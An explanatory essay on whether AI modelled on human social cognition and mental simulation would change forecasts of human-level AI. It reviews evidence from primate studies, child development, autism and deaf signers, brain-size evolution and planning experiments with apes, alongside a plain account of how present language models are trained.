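# Would AI built on the science of human cognition change AI timelines? Social modelling, mental simulation and present machine learning

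## The argument, its premises and its terms

Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, learn, reason and decide. It took shape in the 1950s alongside artificial intelligence (AI), and the two fields exchanged ideas for decades, though they now do so less. The companies behind the strongest AI systems of 2026 train very large neural networks on human text and images, then on tasks with checkable answers. Much of their progress has come from adding data and computing power. Some cognitive scientists and AI researchers think this method leaves out something central to human thought. They attribute human intelligence to the ability to work out what is going on in other minds and the ability to imagine situations that are not present. If they are right, a machine built around those two abilities would behave differently from present machines, and forecasts of when AI will match human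 ability may be based on the wrong kind of system.

Set out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Human intelligence depends on social modelling and mental simulation. Social modelling means representing what other agents believe, want and intend, and using this to predict, teach, persuade or cooperate with them. Mental simulation means running an internal model of a situation forward to see what would happen, without acting in the world.
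2. Present machine learning lacks these capacities, or has them only in a weak form.
3. Present machine learning can neither acquire them nor reach human-level AI without them, so human-level AI needs a different design.
4. Therefore timelines, the estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, should change.

Few people defend all four as stated. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who builds systems that reason with probabilistic programs (code that describes how a situation could have come about, including the role of chance), comes close to defending the first three. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) holds that intelligence starts with modelling a changing world, that human world models include other people and a rough copy of *their* world models, and that systems which only learn patterns in data will tend to be brittle. But Tenenbaum's conclusion is milder than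 step 3, because it calls scaling a reasonable bet for anyone with a trillion dollars to spend and recommends placing a second bet alongside it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now works on systems that learn a predictive model of the world and plan with it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun's blunter view: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." However, LeCun is talking about large language models (LLMs), and the alternative LeCun proposes is also a neural network.

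The argument depends on every step. Step 2 is false if present systems already model minds and run hypotheticals. Step 3 is false if more training would supply these capacities, or if a machine can do the same work without either.

### Where the pairing comes from

Thomas Suddendorf, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reached the pairing by comparing humans with other animals on intelligence, language, culture, morality, theory of mind and mental time travel, which is the ability to revisit past events and imagine possible future ones (*What Separates Us From the Animals*, 2014). Animals show some competence in all six. In each, Suddendorf found that the same two features set people apart: an open-ended ability to imagine and reflect on situations, and a deep drive to link minds with others. Together, these features turned animal communication into language, memory into mental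 time travel, and social traditions into culture that builds on itself.

In Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*, Suddendorf later called these features "nested scenario building" and the "urge to connect". "Nested" means that people can put one scenario inside another, as when they think about their own thinking. The two abilities complement each other because relying only on imagination to make decisions is risky, and other people may know something we don't. For example, a river in northern Australia may look perfect for a swim until the swimmer reads a sign warning of crocodiles.

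Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who collaborates with neuroscientists, came to a similar pair from the history of the brain. *A brief history of intelligence* (Bennett, 2023) divides that history into five breakthroughs, each built on the ones before.

| Breakthrough | Where it appeared | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early bilaterians (small worm-like animals) | Moving towards good things and away from bad ones |
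| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning arbitrary behaviour by trial and error |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Trying out actions internally before taking them |
| Mentalizing | Early primates | Modelling one's own mind and the minds of others |
| Speaking | Early humans | Using words to give other people the same inner simulation |

In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, Bennett maps this sequence onto machines and argues that AI has steering, reinforcement learning and language but has skipped the mammal and primate breakthroughs in the middle. Step 2 follows almost directly from this. The scheme is looser than the table suggests. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, Bennett called it a first approximation, allowed that someone else might count three steps or seven, and denied that it was an explicit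 roadmap for building AI. Bennett also thought the field was unlikely to abandon deep learning within ten years. So even an author who accepts steps 1 and 2 may take "a different design" in step 3 to mean a few additions to present methods.

The two accounts do not quite match. Suddendorf's urge to connect is a motive, while Bennett's mentalizing is a skill, and Suddendorf counts theory of mind among the things the two features produced. Step 1 uses Bennett's version. Neither writer treats simulation as exclusively human. Bennett places it in early mammals, and Suddendorf accepts that rats and great apes have a basic form of it but thinks only people have the open-ended, nested kind.

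Social modelling and mental simulation may also be one capacity rather than two. Bennett describes mentalizing as simulation applied to itself. On this account, an animal that can model its own imagining can place itself in another's position and work out what it would know there. Buckner and Carroll (2006) proposed that a single brain network supports remembering, imagining the future, taking another person's viewpoint and finding one's way, all as forms of internal simulation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise links one network to counterfactual thought and to simulating what others think. *Mental time travel in animals* cites an argument that theory of mind cannot emerge until a creature can think beyond the here and now. If the two are one capacity, a machine that simulated well might gain much of social modelling with little further development. However, shared brain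 regions are weak evidence for a single capacity, since one region can take part in quite different computations.

### What the capacities are, and what they are not

Theory of mind is the part of social modelling that explains and predicts behaviour by attributing mental states such as beliefs and desires. In its classic test, the Sally-Anne task, a child watches a short play with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.

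The correct answer is the basket, because that is where Sally thinks the marble is. Her belief has to be false for the test to work, because if she were right, a child could answer from its own knowledge without considering what Sally believes. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the task in 1985, 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis passed. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), children usually acquire the ability this task tests between the ages of three and four.

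Social modelling is separate from social motivation. Passing the task doesn't require a wish to connect with anyone, and a swindler needs an excellent grasp of what the victim believes but no desire to share thoughts honestly. Learning by imitation is also separate, since an animal could copy a movement without knowing its purpose, but it is harder to distinguish from social modelling. Bennett argues that primates imitate well because they infer the goal, and cites an experiment on intention. The animals had learned that a red mark showed which of two boxes held food. An experimenter then marked one box deliberately and marked the other by seeming to drop the pen. The marks were the same, but the animals went to the box marked on purpose, which a learned link between mark and food would not predict. The result is not conclusive, because a deliberate stroke and a fumble also look different,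 but this kind of evidence could distinguish inferring an intention from following a learned cue.

People use mental simulation to answer "what if" questions. Suddendorf's example is what would happen if some friends played blindman's bluff, the game in which a blindfolded player chases the others, on a busy street. Anyone can imagine the blindfold, the players and the traffic together and work out how the game would end, without having experienced it.

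Prediction doesn't always require simulation. An animal that has learned that a certain sound comes before food can predict the food when it hears the sound, without imagining the stages in between. Simulation goes through those stages, and lets the thinker change an action and run the scene again. Simulation is harder to separate from memory. Tenenbaum distinguishes asking how similar actions turned out in the past from using an understanding of causes to work out how a new action would unfold in a new situation. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the leading hypothesis is that the brain imagines the future by recombining details of remembered events, so simulating something that never happened would still draw on memory.

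Vivid imagery is different from simulation. In *Mental imagery*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2013) treat imagery as the experience of things not present to the senses, and think it helps people plan and rehearse. But a person can picture a friend's still face in sharp detail without running a model forward, and can run one while working through an equation in their head with hardly any imagery. The difference matters a good deal for machines because a program could simulate without having any experience.

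A counterfactual is a hypothetical that changes something known to have happened. Bennett's example is a monkey that has learned rock-paper-scissors, plays rock and loses to paper. Monkeys in this position shift towards scissors, the move that would have won. Trial and error alone would only make rock less attractive, leaving paper and scissors equally likely next time.

### Three readings of "depends"

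Step 1 can mean that these capacities drove the evolution of human intelligence, that children need them to develop adult minds, or that adults use them whenever they think. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and the claims have very different consequences for machines.

The evolutionary reading has the least to do with AI. Bennett suggests that early primates, competing for allies and rank, came under strong pressure to predict one another. Even if this is exactly right, engineers don't need to repeat that history. Bennett also makes this point, arguing that every change to a brain had to benefit the generation that carried it and work within a tight energy limit, while software designers face neither constraint.

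The developmental reading is mainly about data efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. According to Suddendorf, in some contexts great apes perform at the level of children aged 18 to 24 months. After the age of two, children's scenario building improves rapidly, but that of apes does not. Children spend much of their waking time in pretend play, acting out scenes that they later learn to imagine. Bennett, in *What the evolution of our own brains can tell us*, argues that children learn words by attending to an object together with an adult who names it, which ties the word to something the child can already simulate. These points matter much more for a machine that must learn from as little experience as a child has than for one that starts with a large body of text written by adults.

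Steps 2 and 3 depend on the in-use reading. Bennett asks the reader to complete a sentence about standing in a windowless basement and looking towards the sky. Most people imagine the room for a moment and answer that they see the ceiling. In June 2022 GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, completed it with seeing a star. That failure is not evidence about present models, but the example illustrates the claim that people answer some questions by consulting an inner model. A machine that has to answer the same questions faces the same problem.

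An AI system may solve a problem differently from people, and people's way is not always the best. Bennett asks whether a meek man who wears glasses is more likely to be a librarian or a construction worker. Most people imagine the man, say librarian, and forget how many more construction workers there are. A system that weighed the numbers would do better.

Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers must separate what any such intelligence would require from what humans merely happen to have. Bakshi counts a property as required if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of domains. That is the right test for step 3, but nobody can apply it by comparing cases when there is only one. The performance of machines that were not modelled on humans is about the best substitute.

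### What present machine learning is

An LLM is a neural network, which is essentially a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the developers run vast amounts of text through the network. At each position, a training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The aim is to reduce the network's average penalty, which for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9.

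After pretraining, people reward the responses they prefer, which makes the model more helpful and agreeable. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code that must run or mathematics with a known result. The model attempts the task, the program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Transformer* credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining. The developers then freeze the weights. In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

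Most of the strongest systems combine a model with other code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, connects it to tools, tracks progress and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. Such a system can write a program, run it and read the result. One of the harder questions about step 2 is whether this counts as simulation by the system or as a substitute for it.

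The common remark that an LLM "only predicts the next word" does not settle step 2 either way. It accurately describes pretraining and the form of the output, but it doesn't describe what the network has to compute to predict well, and it leaves out the training that rewards success at a task.

"Present machine learning" also covers more than LLMs. Here it means the methods behind today's strongest systems: large neural networks, mostly transformers, trained on human data and by reinforcement learning, and run as agents with tools. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" broadly, to include transformer models that handle images, code and tool commands. Waymo's self-driving cars have learned from more than 200 million miles of road and billions of simulated miles. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, looks ahead through possible moves before it picks one, which is mental simulation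 by any reasonable definition. Bennett accepts this but objects that a board game lacks the noisy information and endless possible actions that an animal has to deal with. Showing that LLMs cannot simulate would therefore not establish step 2. For machine learning as a whole, the dispute is over how general and reliable the capacity for simulation is.

### What a timeline is

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and a timeline is a probability distribution over the date it arrives. One forecaster might put a 25% chance on arrival by 2029, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2045. Another might also put 50% on arrival by 2033 but give a much higher probability to a long delay.

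Arguments that AI still lacks certain capacities affect the shape of a forecaster's probability distribution over timelines. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. A forecaster who agrees should divide the probability between two cases, one in which present methods are enough with ordinary improvements and one in which somebody must first find the missing ideas and then make them work at scale.

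Step 4 is the claim that timelines should change, but it doesn't specify a direction. If progress has to wait for an undiscovered idea, the dates move later. But a design that learned from far less data might advance very fast once someone found it, and present systems can already help with the search. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases a forecast on a brain-like design of this kind, which nobody has yet made. Transformer also raises the possibility that LLMs will cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival method is ready. In that case, a better design could exist in principle without changing the date.

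## Does human intelligence depend on modelling other minds?

If social modelling sets human intelligence apart, young children should outdo other apes mainly at understanding other individuals, and much less at understanding objects. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead by a similar margin on both. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or picking a tool that would work. The other six concerned other agents, and included following a person's gaze, copying a solution and working out what someone was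 trying and failing to do.

| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| All social tasks | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. But the overall social score is the average of three scales, and much of the children's lead came from one of them, social learning. That scale had only three trials, in which a person demonstrated how to solve a problem and the child or ape then tried it. Without it, the children would average about 0.69 and the chimpanzees about 0.49, which cuts the children's lead from 0.38 to 0.20. The theory-of-mind scale covered gaze and intentions but not beliefs,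 and children of this age normally fail the Sally-Anne task. So the toddlers' biggest advantage was in learning from a demonstration, and they had it well before they could explain behaviour by a false belief.

Herrmann and colleagues offer another explanation of their result. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using the noise a hidden reward made to find it. The chimpanzees were far better at the fourth, raking in a reward with a stick. The special human ability may therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's mental states. An engineer who believed this would build a better causal reasoner and expect some social modelling to come with it.

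Differences in how the children and apes lived may explain part of the gap. *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis* criticises a similar comparison led by Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who also worked on the 2007 battery. In that comparison, only the apes were alone and behind a barrier, and the apes and infants had grown up differently. In the 2007 study, every child had a parent in the room, and both children and apes had to learn from a human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes, and that shyness did not predict social scores. Their reply addresses nervousness during the tests but not upbringing, since a two-year-old has spent its whole life with people who point at things and show it what to do.

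### Learning from one another

Tomasello attributes the toddlers' lead to humans having evolved both the skill and the wish to share goals and attention. A child and an adult can look at the same thing, know that they are both looking at it, and work on it together, which makes teaching and language possible. Herrmann and colleagues call these early social skills a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thought. A two-year-old handles quantities about as well as a chimpanzee, but later learns algebra because other people teach it number words, written numerals and methods that took centuries to develop. On this account, a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

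Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, makes a similar case by examining what happens when capable adults lose access to a culture's knowledge. One example is the Burke and Wills expedition of 1860–61, whose members ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and most of them died. They were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a procedure that no individual was likely to work out in time. Bakshi takes from Henrich the conclusion that the unit of adaptive intelligence is the "collective brain", a community of people who learn from each other, rather than the individual mind.

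Other researchers, including Steven Pinker, put individual intelligence first. They think people can improvise solutions to new problems by reasoning about causes, and that learning from others adds to this ability. The two views are partly compatible, because somebody had to make each improvement before anyone else could copy it. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* collects evidence against Tomasello's account of mind reading, helping, imitation and the build-up of culture.

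Even if Henrich is right, it is less clear that cultural learning requires much modelling of minds. Henrich also describes communities that make bitter manioc safe by scraping, washing and waiting over several days. People can follow this process without knowing that it removes cyanide, and a cook who tried to work out which steps mattered might drop an essential one. Such copying requires close attention, patience and some sense of whom to copy. Teaching requires more, because a good teacher has to notice what the pupil doesn't understand. Step 1 of the argument tends to combine learning from others and modelling their beliefs into a single capacity, but these examples strongly support only the first.

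### Group life, diet and the size of the brain

Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist at Oxford, proposed that primates evolved large brains to cope with living in groups, an idea called the social brain hypothesis. A monkey in a stable group has to track its own allies and rivals, as well as how the others get on with each other. A group of *n* animals contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 5 has 10 relationships and a group of 50 has 1,225. Dunbar's main evidence is that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain.

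DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the hypothesis on a much larger sample of primates. After they controlled for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size and several measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it may take more memory and planning, and it supplies more energy to run a brain. DeCasien claims that diet mattered more than social life, but accepts in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017) that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together. In TheScienceBreaker, the team suggests that in humans the technical skill to hunt and cook may have come first, and complex social skills then built on it.

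Later work has restored some support for the role of social life. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the answer depends on what researchers measure. Sociality correlates with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Nobody knows which of these measures best tracks intelligence. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. *Why big brains?* found that every best-fitting model of primate brains included diet, but it also linked whole-brain volume to two measures of sociality.

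A correlation between brain size and group size can't show which caused the other. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that large groups may have favoured big brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made large groups possible. Human brain expansion also happened only once, so there is no second case to compare it with.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) had earlier tried to avoid this problem with a mathematical model, in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. They simulated females who divide their energy between growing brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, and used real measurements to set the energy needed to maintain each tissue. A bigger brain supports more skill, which helps a female obtain energy in four kinds of challenge: facing nature alone, facing it with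 a partner, competing with another individual, or joining a partner to compete with another pair. They ran the model with many mixtures of these challenges and looked for the one that produced a brain and body of human size.

The best match was about 60% challenges faced alone against nature, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% challenges between groups and almost none between individuals. These percentages describe the problems that the simulated females faced, not how much each type of problem contributed to brain growth. Ecology's share of the growth was larger than 60%, because in the model's reconstruction of the human lineage, ecological challenges enlarged the brain and social ones shrank it. Cooperation made brains smaller because an individual could rely on a partner's skill and put less energy into developing her own. Competition between individuals could produce very large brains,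 but in bodies that were too small.

The model is still compatible with a role for culture. In it, human-sized brains evolved only when individuals kept benefiting from learning as they became more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that accumulated knowledge could have this effect, because a learner who has mastered the basics still has plenty to learn from others.

A later version of the model changed the explanation again. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) followed the simulated population over evolutionary time, whereas the 2018 version had calculated only the end point. In the new version, selection favours fertility, never a larger brain directly, and brain size rises because the two are genetically linked through the way the body develops. This link appears when ecological conditions are hard and learning pays off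 in the way that culture might make possible. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore describe human brain size in the model as a by-product.

These models show that human-sized brains could have evolved without a social arms race, which is a real problem for Dunbar's hypothesis, but they don't show that this happened. They include only skills for obtaining energy and do not represent culture explicitly, and the 2018 paper calls its analysis an "illustrative starting point". A model of brain size also can't show what the extra tissue does. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, a 2026 defence of the social view, argues that the main changes in primate brains lie in regions associated with social cognition. So the evolutionary reading of step 1 remains unproven, and the evidence for culture is at least as good as that for social competition.

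### What apes know about other minds

For decades, great apes failed false-belief tests in which they had to choose where to search for food. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) tracked apes' eyes instead. In one video, a man watches somebody in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. In one condition, the man then leaves, and while he is away King Kong moves to the other haystack and then runs off. The man comes back to search. Since King Kong has gone, an ape going only by its own knowledge has no reason to look at either haystack. If it expects the man to act on his false belief, it should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong.

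Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one the man would expect. This is suggestive, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A second scenario, with a stone hidden in a box, gave a clearer result, 17 of 22. However, an ape could succeed by following a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without any idea of belief. Krupenye and colleagues admit that every test of this type is open to that objection.

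Kano et al. (2019) tested whether a simple rule about where people look could explain the apes' behaviour. They first let apes find out whether an unfamiliar barrier was see-through or solid, although it looked solid from a distance. The apes then watched a video of a person standing behind the same kind of barrier while an object moved. Only apes that had found the barrier solid expected the person to be mistaken. The simple rule does not explain this difference, because both groups could see the same things in the video. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports success in a task where the apes had to act as well as look. However, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce the infant experiment whose design Krupenye and colleagues had copied, and concluded that the method does not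 reliably make two-year-olds predict anything. The failure makes the evidence from looking less secure, though it doesn't refute the ape result.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested something closer to communication. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under a cup. A second experimenter sat behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window, and he had to find the food before the bonobo could have it. He then waited ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was. The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when he had not seen where the food was hidden. The study tested three males, each with 24 trials of both kinds. Catherine Crockford, an outside expert quoted by Michigan Public (2025), saw the effect in at least two of them.

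Two published letters offer simpler explanations. In training, the bonobos had learned that when their partner saw the hiding place, they would get the food without pointing. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, argues that they may have pointed less in those trials because pointing had never been necessary. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, give the example of a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key lying outside the window. The prisoner would point at the key whenever a stranger walked by, without any belief about what the stranger knew. They would be more convinced if a bonobo showed surprise when someone who didn't know where the food was found it on the first try among 50 hiding places, because that would mean the bonobo had expected ignorance to have a particular result.

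If the generous reading of these experiments is right, bonobos have a basic theory of mind but do not build up knowledge over generations, so a basic theory of mind is not enough for human-like intelligence. If the critics are right, theory of mind might still be what apes lack. In both cases, apes are poor at watching someone solve a problem and copying the solution, which is what the toddlers did best.

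### People who reason well and pass late

A more direct test of this dependence is to look for people who have one ability without the other. In the 1985 Sally-Anne experiment, only 4 of 20 autistic children passed, compared with 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, even though the autistic children had a higher average mental age. The psychologist Francesca Happé pooled results from several such studies in 1995 and found that autistic children typically had an even chance of passing once their verbal ability reached that of an average nine-year-old, compared with an average four-year-old for other children. Yet many autistic people reason very well, and some are outstanding at mathematics, music or engineering. If general reasoning depended on understanding false beliefs early, this combination should be rare.

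One possible reply is that autistic people who pass false-belief tests do so by a slower, more deliberate route, which puts them at a disadvantage elsewhere. In 2009 Atsushi Senju and colleagues found that autistic adults who could answer false-belief questions correctly did not look ahead to where a mistaken person would search. But their test came from an infant experiment that later failed to replicate. And if a deliberate route does work, that supports the idea that a mind or a machine can arrive at social modelling in more than one way.

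Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, disputes the starting assumption. He argued in 2012 that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs in both directions, and called this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, but researchers record only the autistic side's failure as a deficit. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton's group in 2025 found no reliable difference between any of the chains, so it is now doubtful that mixed groups do worse. But both studies found that autistic people passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did.

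This weakens autism as a counterexample to step 1. Passing the Sally-Anne task late doesn't mean that someone lacks social modelling in general, and autistic people learn language, science and crafts from others like everyone else. The evidence shows that people can be intelligent without passing one test early, but it doesn't include anyone who became highly intelligent with no capacity to learn from other minds.

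Deaf children provide a different kind of test because their access to language varies. Most have hearing parents, and many spend their first years without a language they can fully perceive. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1995 that only about a third of a group of signing deaf children aged 8 to 13 passed the Sally-Anne task, although their non-verbal intelligence was normal. Deafness itself was not the cause, because when Brenda Schick and colleagues studied 176 deaf children in 2007, they found that those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children. Those with hearing parents were delayed, even on versions of the test that used very little language.

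Adults can show the same delay. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create their own sign language when they came together in new schools from the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the first generation of signers, by then in their twenties, did worse on false-belief tasks than younger people who had learned a richer form of the language. Two years later the older signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their scores had risen, though they had held jobs and managed friendships for years before that.

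Researchers disagree about what language contributes to understanding false beliefs. It may help through the grammar of sentences like "she thinks the marble is in the basket", which can be true even if the marble is elsewhere, or through conversation, in which people constantly reveal that they know and want different things. Schick and colleagues found that vocabulary and command of this kind of sentence each predicted success on false-belief problems. But once people can reason about false beliefs, they don't seem to need grammar to do it. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost almost all grammar after brain damage but could still solve false-belief problems.

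Language therefore seems to supply much of the *explicit* understanding of belief, the kind that lets a person say where Sally will look and why, but probably not the whole of social modelling. Apes keep track of what others have seen without any language. Infants may do something similar, although *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several simpler explanations for their success, including the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Late-signing deaf children also had years of play, shared attention and family life before they had much language, and a brain with a long evolutionary history of dealing with others. Their later progress shows how much language can add to these, but nobody has observed a child who had language without them.

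### What kind of dependence is left

The developmental reading of step 1 holds up best, though in a narrower form than its defenders usually give it. People become intelligent in the human way largely by absorbing what others know, which depends on a strong early ability to learn from them but does not require an early grasp of false belief. The claim that adults use social modelling whenever they think is much weaker. Late-signing deaf children score normally on non-verbal reasoning tests while still failing false-belief tasks, and modelling another person's beliefs seems unlikely to help with rotating a shape or checking a proof. Adults do need social modelling for work that involves other people, such as teaching, negotiating, managing or selling, and human-level AI would have to do that work too.

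A machine trained on human text gets much of the benefit of cultural learning without needing a child's social skills. A child has to work out whom to watch, what an adult is pointing at and what a demonstration is for, whereas a language model can absorb a chemistry textbook in pretraining without learning to do any of this. If Henrich is right that human ability is mostly collective, the model has a considerable advantage, because it draws on the writing of millions of people while each child learns from a few dozen. The model's ability to learn this way also counts against the view that engineers must reproduce a toddler's social skills before a machine can become intelligent.

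But the shortcut only covers what people have written down or recorded. A new employee also learns a great deal by watching colleagues, asking why they did something and noticing what they leave unsaid. A system that had to learn this from a few demonstrations would, much like the toddler, gain a lot from inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do.

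## Does human intelligence depend on imagining hypothetical situations?

In 1997, Suddendorf and the psychologist Michael Corballis argued that people use a single ability, mental time travel, to revisit the past and imagine the future. They thought it evolved for looking ahead, since remembering a hungry winter is useful only if it changes what people do before the next one. In *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, Bulley says mental time travel supports explicit goals, joint planning and creative invention.

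Suddendorf and Corballis later compared the ability to staging a play. The imaginer needs a stage to hold the scene in mind, a set that behaves like the physical world, actors who behave like people, and a director who can judge the rehearsal and order another. On this account, foresight draws on social modelling. They claimed that only humans have all of these components. Many animals prepare for the future in other ways. A squirrel born in spring hoards nuts before its first winter, so it can't be acting on a memory of winter.

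An animal can't describe what it is imagining, so researchers judge by how it prepares. In some experiments, apes learned to use a tool at an apparatus, then chose the same tool elsewhere and kept it for later, even overnight. But Seed and Dickerson point out in *Future thinking* that an animal might succeed without imagining any scenario when the future matches what it has already experienced. Preparing for an event with two possible outcomes is a harder test.

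### One reward and two exits

Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf built such a test in 2016 from a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a ball into the top and secretly controls which of the two bottom exits it falls from. Anyone who realises that the ball could come out of either exit should put a hand under each, but the experimenter neither explains nor demonstrates this. Each child watched some drops and then had 12 chances to catch the ball.

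Most four-year-olds used two hands to cover both exits on the first trial and kept doing so. None of the two-year-olds did this on the first trial, and many of the younger children who tried it later went back to using one hand. The chimpanzees and orangutans, which were trying to catch food, behaved like the two-year-olds. Going back to one hand suggests not understanding why two hands always work, because anyone who understood would have no reason to stop.

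Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018), in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*, tested whether small children struggle with the forked tube because they find it hard to use both hands at once. The researchers added a second apparatus with two separate tubes, and dropped a ball down each at the same time. Catching both balls required the same action as the forked tube, but the 32 children, aged two and a half, were much more likely to do it, so their difficulty with the forked tube was not mainly physical.

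The evidence for chimpanzees is less clear. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, ran a similar comparison. The chimpanzees covered both exits on 24.4% of trials when two rewards were certain to fall and on 3.4% when one reward could fall from either side. The difference is large, but the chimpanzees usually didn't use both hands even when the outcome was certain. They also had less reason to use both when two rewards were falling, because one hand was enough to guarantee a reward.

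Preparing for two outcomes also differs from imagining them. Seed and Dickerson cite an experiment in which a toy mouse could go down either side of a forked slide. Only a minority of children aged three to five put a mat at the bottom of each side. Yet the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way.

Jan Engelmann, a psychologist at Berkeley, and several colleagues therefore looked for actions that suit chimpanzees better. In *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021) had chimpanzees pull a rope. They hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each on its own platform, and ran a single rope through both platforms. A chimpanzee could bring in both containers by pulling both ends of the rope together, but if it pulled only one end, it got one container and lost the other. The chimpanzees pulled both ends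 more often when they didn't know where the apple was.

In that experiment the apple was already in place, and the chimpanzee only lacked information. *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) tested an event that had not happened yet. Two pieces of food sat on tilting platforms, and a human competitor dropped a stone down a tube to tip one of them out of the chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzee could keep a platform level by holding it. The 15 chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials when the tube was forked, so the stone could hit either platform, and on 49% when the tube had one exit and only one platform was at risk.

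Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, were not persuaded that the chimpanzees had done so. The chimpanzees held both platforms on half of the single-tube trials, when they had no reason to. On the first trial the two conditions hardly differed, with eight chimpanzees holding both platforms under the forked tube and seven under the single one. A chimpanzee might also hold both platforms because it wanted both pieces of food, and the forked tube's second exit could draw attention to the platform below it.

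In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept that the second exit could have had this effect. They argue that the rope experiment didn't have this problem, and that chimpanzees in it tended to stop searching once they had found the apple, which suggests they expected only one piece. But they also report that chimpanzees did not reason as expected in another task, where one location certainly held a reward and the other only might.

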